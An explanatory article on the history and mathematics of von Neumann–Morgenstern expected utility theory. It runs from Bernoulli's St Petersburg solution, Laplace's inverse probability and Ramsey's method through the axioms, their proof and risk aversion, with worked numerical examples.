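# Von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility and why "classical" decision theory is Bayesian

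## Expected value, utility and probability before 1944

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A rational person assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest weighted average. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, but its modern foundation dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if she were maximising this average.

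Writers often call expected utility theory "classical" decision theory, yet the rational agent of economics, who maximises expected utility, is thoroughly Bayesian, according to the historian of economics Giocoli (2011) in *From Wald to Savage*. These labels conflict in statistics, where Bayesian methods are now contrasted with "frequentist or classical" ones, as Fienberg (2006) observes in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* The conflict is partly an accident of vocabulary and partly substantive. The theory combines utility and probability, which developed separately, and whether it deserves the name Bayesian depends mostly on what one takes the probabilities to be.

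### States, acts and lotteries

An example from *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (Schmeidler and Wakker, 1990) illustrates the basic vocabulary. A market vendor must decide today whether to order fifty portions of ice cream for tomorrow. Each portion costs her one dollar and sells for two. If the weather is nice, the nearby school lets the children go to the market and she sells everything. Otherwise, she sells nothing and the ice cream spoils.

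| | Nice weather | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Order fifty portions | gain 50 dollars | lose 50 dollars |
| Order none | 0 | 0 |

The columns are states, which are ways the world might be, each described fully enough to determine what every option leads to. The rows are acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. An outcome is what the decision-maker ends up with, described in every respect that matters to her. The description must be this complete because, in this framework, the desirability of an outcome may not depend on the state that produced it. If the vendor gets more enjoyment from fifty dollars when it is sunny, the sunshine belongs in the description of the outcome.

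Now suppose that the probability of nice weather is 0.6. Probabilities are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the states. With these probabilities, the vendor can describe ordering without mentioning the weather, as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Here the lottery is a gain of 50 dollars with probability 0.6 and a loss of 50 dollars with probability 0.4. Its expected value is the average of these sums weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 dollars. Not ordering has an expected value of zero. If expected value is the right guide, she should order, as she should whenever the probability of nice weather is above one half.

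### The St Petersburg game

Early writers on games of chance thought that expected value was the right guide. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli sent his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort a problem that challenged this view. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and the payment doubles with each further toss. What is Paul's position worth?

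Heads first comes up on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats. Each possible length of the game therefore adds half a ducat to the expected value, and the sum ½ + ½ + ½ + … grows without limit. Under the accepted rule, Paul should refuse any price for his place in the game. Nicolas thought that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell it for twenty ducats.

His cousin Daniel took up the problem in a Latin memoir of 1738, published in English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He started with a simpler case, in which a very poor man finds a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Bernoulli thought that the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so the difference must lie in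 how useful the money is to each of them. Bernoulli concluded that one should average the utilities of the gains rather than their amounts.

To calculate with this idea, he assumed that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to the fortune a person already has. This means dy = b·dx/x, where x is the fortune, y the utility and b a constant. Adding up the small gains gives y = b·log(x/α), where α is the starting fortune. He supported the assumption by comparing two men who live off the income from their fortunes, one with 100,000 ducats and the other with 100,000 half-ducats. A ducat means to the first what a half-ducat means to the second, so a gain of one ducat brings the second man twice the utility it brings the first. He admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom, but set them aside as rare.

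A sure sum is then worth as much as a gamble when its logarithm equals the probability-weighted average of the logarithms of the gamble's outcomes. Undoing the logarithms turns the average into a product, and Paul's place in the game is worth

(α + 1)^½ × (α + 2)^¼ × (α + 4)^⅛ × (α + 8)^(1/16) × … − α.

If Paul owns nothing, the first factor is 1 and the others are powers of two with exponents 1/4, 2/8, 3/16 and so on. These exponents add up to 1, so the game is worth exactly two ducats to him. (Schmeidler and Wakker start the prizes at two dollars instead of one, so they get four.) If Paul has ten ducats, he should value the game at about three, with a hundred at about four, and with a thousand at about six.

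Those are the prices at which Paul would part with a place he already holds. A buyer has to pay first and play afterwards, so the most he should offer is the price x that solves

(α + 1 − x)^½ × (α + 2 − x)^¼ × (α + 4 − x)^⅛ × … = α.

For someone with a fortune of a hundred ducats, the buying price is about 4.36 ducats and the selling price 4.39, and the gap shrinks as the fortune grows. Bernoulli said only that someone would need a "tremendous fortune" to pay twenty ducats. Each doubling of the fortune adds roughly half a ducat to the value of the game, so the fortune needed is about 300 billion ducats.

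The same reasoning changes the ice-cream vendor's decision. If she owns 100 dollars and has logarithmic utility, ordering gives her an expected utility of 0.6 × log 150 + 0.4 × log 50, which equals the utility of having about 97 dollars for certain. That is less than the 100 dollars she keeps by not ordering, so she should order only if the probability of nice weather exceeds about 0.63. At 0.6, ordering has a higher expected value than not ordering but a lower expected utility.

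Bernoulli applied the theory to insurance. Caius, a merchant in Petersburg, expects goods from Amsterdam that will be worth 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred usually sink at that time of year, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but the insurer charges 800. Caius should still buy the insurance if his other wealth is less than 5,043 rubles, and the insurer should offer it only if he has at least 14,243. Both can therefore gain in expected utility, even though the contract on average transfers 300 rubles from Caius to the insurer.

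The basic idea does not depend on the logarithm. In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had written to Nicolas with much the same solution but different utility curves. If no fortune above 2²⁴ ducats (about 17 million) is worth more to Paul than that sum, the game is worth about 13 ducats. If utility grows as the square root of money, it is worth about 2.9. The logarithm also does not resolve every version of the problem. If the prizes grow fast enough, for example as e raised to the power 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected logarithm is infinite too. Only a utility with an upper limit, such as Cramer's first suggestion, keeps expected utility finite in every game of this kind.

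A deeper gap is that Bernoulli gave reasons for his utility curve but hardly any for averaging utilities. He laid it down as a "fundamental rule" that one multiplies each utility by the number of ways it can occur, adds the products, and divides by the total number of cases. A reader could accept everything he says about the poor man and the rich man and still ask why she should go by the average rather than, say, guard against the worst case or give some weight to the spread of utilities.

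### Laplace and the probability of causes

Caius knows that five ships in a hundred sink. Most people have to estimate how dangerous a route is from the ships they have seen arrive or fail to arrive. Mathematicians long called this kind of reasoning, from observed effects to an unknown cause, inverse probability.

Suppose that the route is either safe, with a loss rate of 5 per cent, or dangerous, with a loss rate of 20 per cent, and that Caius has no more reason to believe one than the other. He gives each a probability of one half. These are his prior probabilities, the ones he holds before seeing any data. One ship sails, and it sinks. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the data:

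P(cause | data) = P(data | cause) × P(cause) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the causes.

The probability that the route is dangerous, given the shipwreck, is therefore (0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.8. If Caius had begun 90% sure that the route was safe, the same shipwreck would have raised his probability that it was dangerous only from 0.1 to about 0.31.

The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay was published in 1763, after his death. Fienberg points out that Bayes solved one special case and did not state the general formula. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the general version, and apparently did not know of Bayes' essay when he wrote his 1774 memoir on the probability of causes. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes the memoir as the first widely read presentation of the method.

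Laplace assumed that all causes are equally probable beforehand, so the priors cancel. The probability of a cause given an event is then the probability of the event given that cause, divided by the sum of such probabilities over all the causes. Gill (2021), in *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens"*, reconstructs the derivation. Laplace asked for the probability that an event will happen again, given that it has happened once, twice or k times already, and wrote each answer both directly and as an average over the causes. Equating the two gives a system of linear equations in the unknown probabilities of the causes, with only one solution. In the shipping example, averaging over the possible routes after the first wreck gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17 that the next ship sinks, which we can calculate without knowing the route.

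The memoir also contains a decision problem, though Laplace did not describe it in those terms. An astronomer has three conflicting observations of when a phenomenon occurred and must report a single moment. Laplace supposed that errors in either direction are equally likely and that very large errors have vanishing probability. He also supposed, more tacitly than explicitly in Gill's reading, that before the observations no moment was more probable than another. These assumptions give a posterior curve over the possible true moments. He then considered two ways of picking a middle. One is the moment that the truth is as likely to precede as to follow. The other is the moment that minimizes the sum of the possible errors, each multiplied by its probability.

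Laplace proved that the estimate with the smallest expected error is the median of the posterior distribution. If an astronomer moves his estimate of when an event occurred one second later, his error grows by a second for every possible true moment before the estimate and shrinks by a second for every one after it. The move therefore lowers his expected error as long as more than half the probability lies after the estimate. With true moments of 0, 1 and 5 minutes past the hour and posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the best estimate is 1 minute, with an expected error of 1.9 minutes. Reporting the mean, 2.3 minutes, would raise the expected error to 2.16. In modern terms, Laplace chose the action that minimises posterior expected loss, which is still how a Bayesian statistician produces an estimate.

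### Degrees of belief and long-run frequencies

Laplace took probability to be a measure of ignorance. He held that every event follows necessarily from the laws of nature, and that the equally possible cases we count are those we are "equally undecided about" (*Essay on probabilities*). On this view, when Caius says that the route is dangerous with probability 0.8, he is stating a degree of belief, and he can have one about anything he does not know.

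On the rival view, a probability is the frequency with which something happens in a long run of trials. The 5 per cent and the 20 per cent make sense as frequencies because many ships sail. The 0.8 does not, because there is only one route, which is either safe or dangerous, and no long run of routes of which four in five are dangerous. Between 1837 and 1843 at least six authors, including Siméon-Denis Poisson, John Stuart Mill and Antoine Augustin Cournot, distinguished the probabilities of things from the probabilities of our beliefs about things, apparently without knowing of one another's work. Fienberg takes this account from the historian Lorraine Daston.

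The critics also objected to the equal priors. If the loss rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent and Caius spreads his belief evenly over that range, then after a single wreck on a single voyage he must assign a probability of two-thirds to the next ship sinking, which no merchant would accept. The meaning of "evenly" is also unclear, because ignorance alone gives no reason to spread belief evenly over the loss rate rather than over its square. The first choice gives a probability of one half that the loss rate is below 50 per cent, while the second gives one quarter.

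Even so, inverse probability remained the working method of statisticians through the nineteenth century. Fienberg attributes this to the lack of a systematic, usable alternative based on frequencies. That changed only after the English statistician Ronald Fisher moved away from inverse methods between 1912 and 1922.

### What makes a decision-maker Bayesian

In Giocoli's account, a Bayesian decision-maker has probabilistic beliefs about any fact she does not know, updates her prior beliefs by Bayes' rule as she gets new information, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In a footnote he adds a requirement for setting up the problem, taken from the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, that a state should resolve all uncertainty, including uncertainty about how the decision-maker gets her information.

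The vendor with 100 dollars and logarithmic utility believes in nice weather to degree 0.6. This is below her threshold of 0.63, so she does not order. She then hears a forecast of sunshine from a forecaster who predicts sunshine before 80 per cent of nice days and 30 per cent of bad ones. Her posterior probability of nice weather is (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.8, which is above the threshold, so she orders.

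In the eighteenth century, neither Bernoulli nor Laplace combined maximising expected utility with revising probabilities. Bernoulli maximised expected utility, but he got his probabilities from counting cases in games of chance or ships in the harbour, and he did not revise them in his memoir. Laplace assigned probabilities to unknown causes and revised them in the light of data, but he minimised the size of an astronomer's error without considering its consequences for anyone.

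### Why "average utility" lost its meaning

An economist of the 1930s would already have objected to the word "average". Since the beginning of the century, Vilfredo Pareto and others had argued that a person's choices are the only secure evidence about her utility. *Preference*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and utilities of 100, 0 and −8 fit them equally well. Under the positivism of the time, a claim that no observation could confirm or refute counted as meaningless, and "tea gives her twice the utility of coffee" seemed to be such a claim. Economists also found that they could do without such claims. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand using only the order of preferences.

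A utility that carries only this order is ordinal, and one cannot sensibly average ordinal utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one gamble offers utilities of 2 and 4 with equal chances and another offers 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if only the order counts, one may relabel the best outcome 10 instead of 5, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes it the better choice. The vendor's case is worse still for Bernoulli, because money and the logarithm of money rank sums of money in the same order. To an ordinalist they are the same utility function, yet at a probability of 0.6 ordering the ice cream maximizes the expected value of only one of them.

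Restoring expected utility requires measuring utility only up to a choice of zero and unit, as we measure temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, so 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The two scales still always agree on which of two intervals is larger. A utility scale of this kind is called cardinal. Changing its zero and unit turns every utility u into a·u + b, with a positive, and changes every expected utility in the same way, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. The ordinalists wanted to know which facts about a person could determine the relative sizes of the gaps between her utilities.

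### Ramsey's way out

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found such facts in 1926, in "Truth and Probability". He considered choices between gambles as well as choices between sure things, because how much risk a person will take to get something shows how much she wants it. But her choices between gambles depend on both her beliefs and her desires, so we can't infer either without knowing the other, and at the start we know neither.

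Ramsey broke the circle with a proposition whose truth does not matter to her in itself, for instance that the number of stars is even. Call it N, and suppose that she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Amsterdam. Offer her "Cardiff if N, Amsterdam if not" against "Amsterdam if N, Cardiff if not". If she is indifferent, and if she ranks gambles by expected utility, then with p as her degree of belief in N,

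p·u(Cardiff) + (1 − p)·u(Amsterdam) = p·u(Amsterdam) + (1 − p)·u(Cardiff),

which holds only if p = ½. No one has had to ask her for a number.

This one belief is enough to measure her utilities. Let Amsterdam have utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble on N between Cardiff and Amsterdam, Bangkok has utility ½. If she is indifferent between a weekend at the coast and a gamble on N between Bangkok and Amsterdam, the weekend has utility ¼. Further gambles of this kind can divide the scale as finely as one likes. Her utilities then determine her other degrees of belief. If she is indifferent between the weekend at the coast and "Cardiff if it rains tomorrow, Amsterdam if not", her degree of belief in rain is ¼. In general, if she is indifferent between a for certain and "b if X, c if not", her degree of belief in X is (u(a) − u(c)) ÷ (u(b)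 − u(c)).

Ramsey's method answers the ordinalist because it uses only preferences as evidence. It also does more than defend Bernoulli's theory, because it derives probabilities as well as utilities from those preferences. These probabilities are degrees of belief, and they don't have to be based on games of chance or observed frequencies. Ramsey listed eight axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the method to work. He argued that anyone who satisfies them has a unique set of probabilities and a utility scale that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

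Ramsey's argument had gaps. Schmeidler and Wakker remark that he did not completely formalise his model, and Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the theorem "somewhat incomplete". Some of the axioms are also hard to defend as demands of reason. They require that there is a neutral proposition believed to degree one half, and that some reward lies exactly midway between any two others, but a person does not seem irrational merely because their world lacks these things. An offer can also alter the beliefs it is supposed to measure, an objection that *Preference* raises against von Neumann's later method too. A woman who is seriously offered peace in Syria if the number of stars is even, and the ability to play the piano if it is odd, learns something surprising about what is possible.

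Hardly any economists noticed Ramsey's paper, which appeared in a posthumous collection in 1931, the year after he died. Meanwhile, ordinalism became the common view in economics, and Franz Alt's 1936 construction of cardinal utility, which didn't use gambles, did not change that. In *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*, Lengwiler (2008) thinks this is typical of the subject, in which the earliest statements of the theory were the most powerful, weaker ones followed, and economists took surprisingly long to recognize the theory's value. Von Neumann rediscovered the central idea in a simpler form, in which the decision-maker chooses among lotteries whose probabilities she already knows. His version doesn't need Ramsey's neutral proposition, but it measures only her utilities, whereas Ramsey's also measured her beliefs.

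## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 and 1947

Utility was a side issue for von Neumann and Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which is about games of strategy and about markets where a few buyers and sellers have to anticipate one another. They called their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic".

A small game shows why they needed it. Ann and an opponent each secretly choose left or right. Ann wins 100 dollars if both choose left, 40 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. The opponent wants her to do as badly as possible. If Ann always picks the same side, an opponent who notices will pick the other, so she does better to choose at random. If she goes left with probability p, she has a chance p of winning 100 against an opponent who goes left, and a chance 1 − p of winning 40 against one who goes right. She protects herself best when these two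 prospects are equally good. Suppose nothing has utility 0, 100 dollars has utility 1 and 40 dollars has utility u. Then p = (1 − p)·u, so p = u/(1 + u). She should go left about 29 per cent of the time if u is 0.4, and 37.5 per cent if u is 0.6. Someone who knows only that she prefers 100 to 40 and 40 to nothing can conclude only that p is between 0 and one half.

Players who randomise therefore need utilities that they can average. Schmeidler and Wakker describe the theory as a guide for playing games of this sort, in which the player really can construct any lottery she likes over her own strategies. For the body of the book, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone wants money, or some other freely divisible and transferable commodity, and that its quantity measures satisfaction. They expected many economists to see this as a step back from indifference curves, which ordinalists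 used to connect all the bundles of goods that a person likes equally well. So in the first chapter they argued that the numerical part of the assumption required assuming very little. The 1944 edition contained their axioms and promised a proof in a journal, but the proof appeared instead as an appendix to the second edition, in 1947.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not think that probabilities could handle every uncertainty. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, does not control the weather, but he can assign probabilities to it and take an expectation. They insisted that a trader in a market, who faces other people, cannot describe those people's actions by "statistical assumptions", because those people are reasoning too. A Bayesian would assign probabilities to other people's actions, as she would to anything else she does not know. The theory of utility covers only Crusoe's kind of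 uncertainty, and von Neumann and Morgenstern took its probabilities to be long-run frequencies.

### Measuring a preference with a chance

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Pareto had pointed out that her utilities become cardinal if she can also tell which of these two preferences is stronger, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that reproducible observations could establish such a comparison. They instead considered her choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that a fifty-fifty chance device will fill with tea or milk. If she chooses the coffee, her preference for coffee over milk is stronger than her preference for tea over coffee.

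Varying the chance makes the measurement exact. If she is indifferent between coffee and a glass that has probability α of containing tea and 1 − α of containing milk, then α is the utility gap between coffee and milk as a fraction of the gap between tea and milk. Ramsey used the same method, except that he had to get an even chance from a proposition whose truth she did not care about.

A critic could object that this begs the question, because it takes for granted that one preference can exceed another. The authors replied that they had assumed only that people can imagine events combined with probabilities. They compared the combination to the centre of gravity of two weights. Once coordinates describe the positions of the weights, their centre of gravity is a weighted average of the coordinates. For utility they wanted a rule f that assigns numbers in the same way:

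- if u is preferable to v, then f(u) > f(v);
- f(αu + (1 − α)v) = α·f(u) + (1 − α)·f(v).

The left side of the second line contains a gamble, and the right side is an ordinary sum. The axioms are conditions on a person's preferences that guarantee such numbers exist.

### The original axioms

The 1944 axioms are about "abstract utilities" u, v and w. Each stands for a full set of alternatives that a person likes equally well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern write u > v when u is preferable to v, and αu + (1 − α)v for the prospect of u with probability α and v with probability 1 − α, where 0 < α < 1. The axioms come in three groups.

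1. Ordering. For any u and v, exactly one of u = v, u > v and u < v holds. If u > v and v > w, then u > w.
2. Ordering and combining. If u < v, then u < αu + (1 − α)v. If u < w < v, then some α makes αu + (1 − α)v < w. Both conditions also hold with every inequality reversed.
3. Algebra of combining. αu + (1 − α)v = (1 − α)v + αu. And α(βu + (1 − β)v) + (1 − α)v = γu + (1 − γ)v, where γ = αβ.

The second group of axioms means that even a chance of something better is an improvement, and that a wonderful or terrible prospect can't reverse a preference if its probability is small enough. The third means that the order in which the prospects are listed doesn't matter, and that a draw in two stages is as good as a single draw with the probabilities multiplied. If you toss a coin for the right to toss a coin for tea, and get milk in every other case, you have a one-in-four chance of tea.

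Von Neumann and Morgenstern suspected that the rule about two stages might have a deeper significance. They asked, "Have we not shown too much?", because they had derived the averaging of utilities from axioms that do not mention averages. Perhaps a person gets some pleasure or displeasure from the mere act of taking a chance. Someone who enjoys suspense might well prefer two tosses to one draw with the same odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered that the rule was plausible unless one used a much more refined psychology than economics then had, and that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be stated without contradiction on their axioms. They thus conceded that the axioms exclude people who prefer two tosses for the suspense.

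The list also lacks an explicit independence axiom, the condition that has since drawn most of the objections. Independence is instead built into the choice of objects, because equally good things count as a single object u. If a person likes a cup of tea and a slice of cake equally well, both are the same u, so a gamble between tea and milk is by definition the same as a gamble between cake and milk at the same odds. This makes the substantive assumption that she may always swap equally good things inside a gamble.

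### The four axioms in use today

Modern versions of the theorem apply the axioms directly to lotteries. The version in HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* comes from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen. P ≽ Q means that the person likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q, P ≻ Q that she strictly prefers P, and P ~ Q that she is indifferent. The mixture αP + (1 − α)Q is a compound lottery in which she plays P with probability α and Q otherwise.

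A compound lottery collapses into a simple one when we multiply the probabilities along each path and add them up for each outcome. Suppose P gives 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. An even mixture of P and Q then gives 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, and 0, 1 and 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.15 and 0.2. The modern version treats the compound lottery and its collapsed form as the same lottery, which is the old rule about two-stage draws.

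Completeness requires her to be able to compare any two lotteries:

P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. She breaks the completeness axiom. Whether this is possible depends on what a preference is. If her preferences are what she chooses, she can't break the axiom, because she has to choose something. If they are judgments about what is better, she may have made no judgment, and many philosophers think rationality doesn't require her to make one.

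Transitivity requires her comparisons to line up:

if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.

A buyer might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks, and find B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and yet A strictly better than C. If she owns A, she should be willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then pay something to get A back, which leaves her with the same car and less money. The philosopher John Broome thinks that such cases only seem to violate transitivity. If the comparison changes what a car is like for her, that change belongs in the description of the car. This fits the requirement that an outcome include everything that matters to her, but it also makes transitivity harder to violate and so less informative.

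Continuity requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that probabilities cannot offset it:

if P ≻ Q ≻ R, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αP + (1 − α)R ≻ Q ≻ βP + (1 − β)R.

Let P be a gain of ten dollars, Q no change and R death. Many people feel they would not risk their lives for ten dollars at any odds, which violates the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, and so accept a tiny risk of death.

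Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leave the preference between them as it was:

P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R, for every α above 0 and up to 1.

Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a coin toss between coffee and milk to a coin toss between tea and milk, because coffee goes well with milk. Her preferences break the independence axiom, and her reason is bad, since the toss will never give her both drinks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on the same point, noting that the prospects in a mixture exclude each other and so cannot complement each other. The economist Maurice Allais later produced cases in which breaking the axiom looks much more sensible.

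### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. The person can rank them because her preferences are complete and transitive. Call the best b and the worst w. If she is indifferent between b and w, she is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant utility function represents her preferences, so suppose b ≻ w. Write [α] for the lottery that gives b with probability α and w otherwise. The proof works by finding, for every lottery, the [α] that she likes exactly as much.

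We first show that she prefers a higher chance of the best outcome. Let α > β. Since b ≻ w, mixing both sides with w gives [α] ≻ w by independence. The lottery [β] is a mixture of [α] and w with weights β/α and 1 − β/α, since its chance of b is (β/α) × α = β. Replacing the w in this mixture with [α], which she prefers to w, improves the mixture by independence and turns it into [α]. Hence [α] ≻ [β].

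Next, every outcome x matches some chance of the best outcome. If x ~ b the chance is 1, and if x ~ w it is 0. Otherwise, as α rises from 0 to 1, [α] goes from worse than x to better than x. Let α* be the switch point, the least upper bound of the chances at which [α] is no better than x. If [α*] were worse than x, by continuity we could mix in a little of b and the result would still be worse than x, so the switch would come later. If [α*] were better than x, we could mix in a little of w and the result would still be better than x, so the switch would come earlier. Both are impossible, so [α*] ~ x. No other chance works, because [α] always improves as α rises.

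The utility of x, written u(x), is this matching chance, so u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. The HET Website presents these two steps as lemmas. Some authors shorten the second step by taking the existence of a matching chance as the continuity axiom, and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list other forms of continuity that suffice for the theorem.

Now take any lottery P that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace x₁ by [u(x₁)]. She is indifferent between the two, so by independence she is also indifferent between P and the altered lottery. Do the same for x₂ and so on to xₙ. By transitivity,

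P ~ p₁[u(x₁)] + p₂[u(x₂)] + … + pₙ[u(xₙ)].

The lottery on the right is compound, but it has only two final prizes, b and w. Collapsing it gives b with probability

U(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

So P ~ [U(P)], and U(P) is the expected utility of P. Since she prefers a higher chance of b, she likes P at least as much as Q exactly when U(P) ≥ U(Q), which proves the theorem. On this scale, an expected utility is itself a probability. She is indifferent between P and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability U(P) and the worst outcome otherwise.

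The converse is easier to prove. Anyone who ranks lotteries by an average of utilities satisfies completeness and transitivity, because the real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. She satisfies independence because adding the same amount (1 − α)U(R) to αU(P) and αU(Q) does not change which is larger. She satisfies continuity because, if U(Q) lies strictly between U(P) and U(R), some weighted average of U(P) and U(R) lies above U(Q) and another lies below it. The axioms are therefore equivalent to expected utility maximisation, and anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one axiom or the rule for collapsing compound lotteries.

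With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst. In that case, HET Website's proof starts from any two lotteries where the person prefers one to the other, and gives them utilities 1 and 0. It assigns utilities to the lotteries ranked between them, then extends the scale to wider and wider intervals, checking that the overlapping scales agree. Each lottery still has only finitely many prizes, so the theorem does not cover the St Petersburg game. The mathematics is not in dispute, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

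### A worked example

Let the possible prizes be 100, 40 and 0 dollars, and suppose that a woman judges 40 dollars for sure to be exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of 100 dollars, with nothing otherwise. Then u(100) = 1, u(40) = 0.6 and u(0) = 0. She has to choose between these two lotteries:

| | Chance of 100 | Chance of 40 | Chance of 0 | Average money | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
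| Even chance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Mostly 40 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 38 | 0.52 |

The second expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.52, so she should prefer the second lottery, although it pays 12 dollars less on average. She is indifferent between 40 dollars and a 0.6 chance of 100 dollars, so we can replace her 0.7 chance of 40 dollars with a 0.42 chance of 100 dollars and a 0.28 chance of nothing, as in the substitution step of the proof. The lottery then gives 100 dollars with probability 0.52 and nothing with probability 0.48, which is better than an even chance of the same prizes.

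Her one answer about the 40 dollars determines how she must rank every lottery over the three prizes, so the ranking is only as reliable as that answer. The second lottery scores 0.1 + 0.7·u(40), which beats 0.5 only if u(40) exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. If she had answered 0.55, she would have had to prefer the even chance under the theory.

### Uniqueness

The choice of 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes was a convention. Suppose that some other function v also ranks her lotteries correctly by its average. She is indifferent between x and [u(x)], so v must give them the same value:

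v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))·u(x).

This has the form v = a·u + c, where a = v(b) − v(w) is positive and c = v(w). So her preferences fix her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. For example, we could give 0, 40 and 100 dollars the utilities 20, 50 and 70. The even chance then has an expected utility of 45 and the other lottery 46, so she still prefers the other lottery.

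### What the numbers mean

In Bernoulli's theory, a person takes the gamble because its average utility is high. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, her preferences among lotteries come first and the utilities summarise them. In the example, u(40) is 0.6 because the woman is indifferent between 40 dollars and the 0.6 chance, not the other way round. When economists call her a maximiser of expected utility, they mean that she chooses as if she were calculating it, even if she has never heard of utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared her to someone who has only a hazy sense of heat and light and doesn't measure them, as physicists do.

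Utilities are therefore not amounts of pleasure. Suppose that 40 dollars gives her 0.36 times as much pleasure as 100 dollars, and that she ranks lotteries by the average of the square root of pleasure. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so she makes exactly the same choices as someone who gets 0.6 times as much pleasure from 40 dollars as from 100 and ranks lotteries by average pleasure. The uniqueness result does not rule this out, because it compares only functions whose plain averages rank the lotteries correctly, and her pleasure is not such a function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

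We also cannot compare utilities between people. If two people have the same preferences over holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and over all lotteries among them, the same utilities fit both. Yet one may love Cardiff while the other finds it merely the least bad of the three (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Scaling both people's utilities from 0 to 1 only hides this difference, so the sum of their utilities means nothing without further assumptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they were considering the utilities of one person only. Even so, Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, found misleading statements about the theory still appearing 45 years after the book.

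### Risk aversion

If the woman's utility rose in a straight line from 0 to 100 dollars, 40 dollars would have a utility of 0.4. Its utility is 0.6, which lies above that line. If the rest of her curve is also steep at first and flatter later, it is concave. The utility of an average sum of money is then at least as high as the average of the utilities, so she never prefers a gamble to receiving its expected value for certain. Economists call this risk aversion. She prefers 40 dollars to a 0.4 chance of 100 dollars, although the gamble's expected value is also 40 dollars, and she is indifferent only when the chance reaches 0.6. The gamble then has an expected value of 60 dollars, so she is willing to give up 20 dollars, the risk premium, to avoid the risk. Someone whose utility is a straight line is risk-neutral and ranks gambles by expected value, while someone whose curve bends upwards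 prefers a gamble to its expected value.

A standard measure of how sharply the utility curve bends at a sum x is −u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ is the slope of the curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant does not change this measure. For Bernoulli's logarithm it equals 1/x, so aversion to a risk of a given size falls as wealth grows. This is why his rich insurer could profitably take over a risk that the merchant Caius was glad to be rid of.

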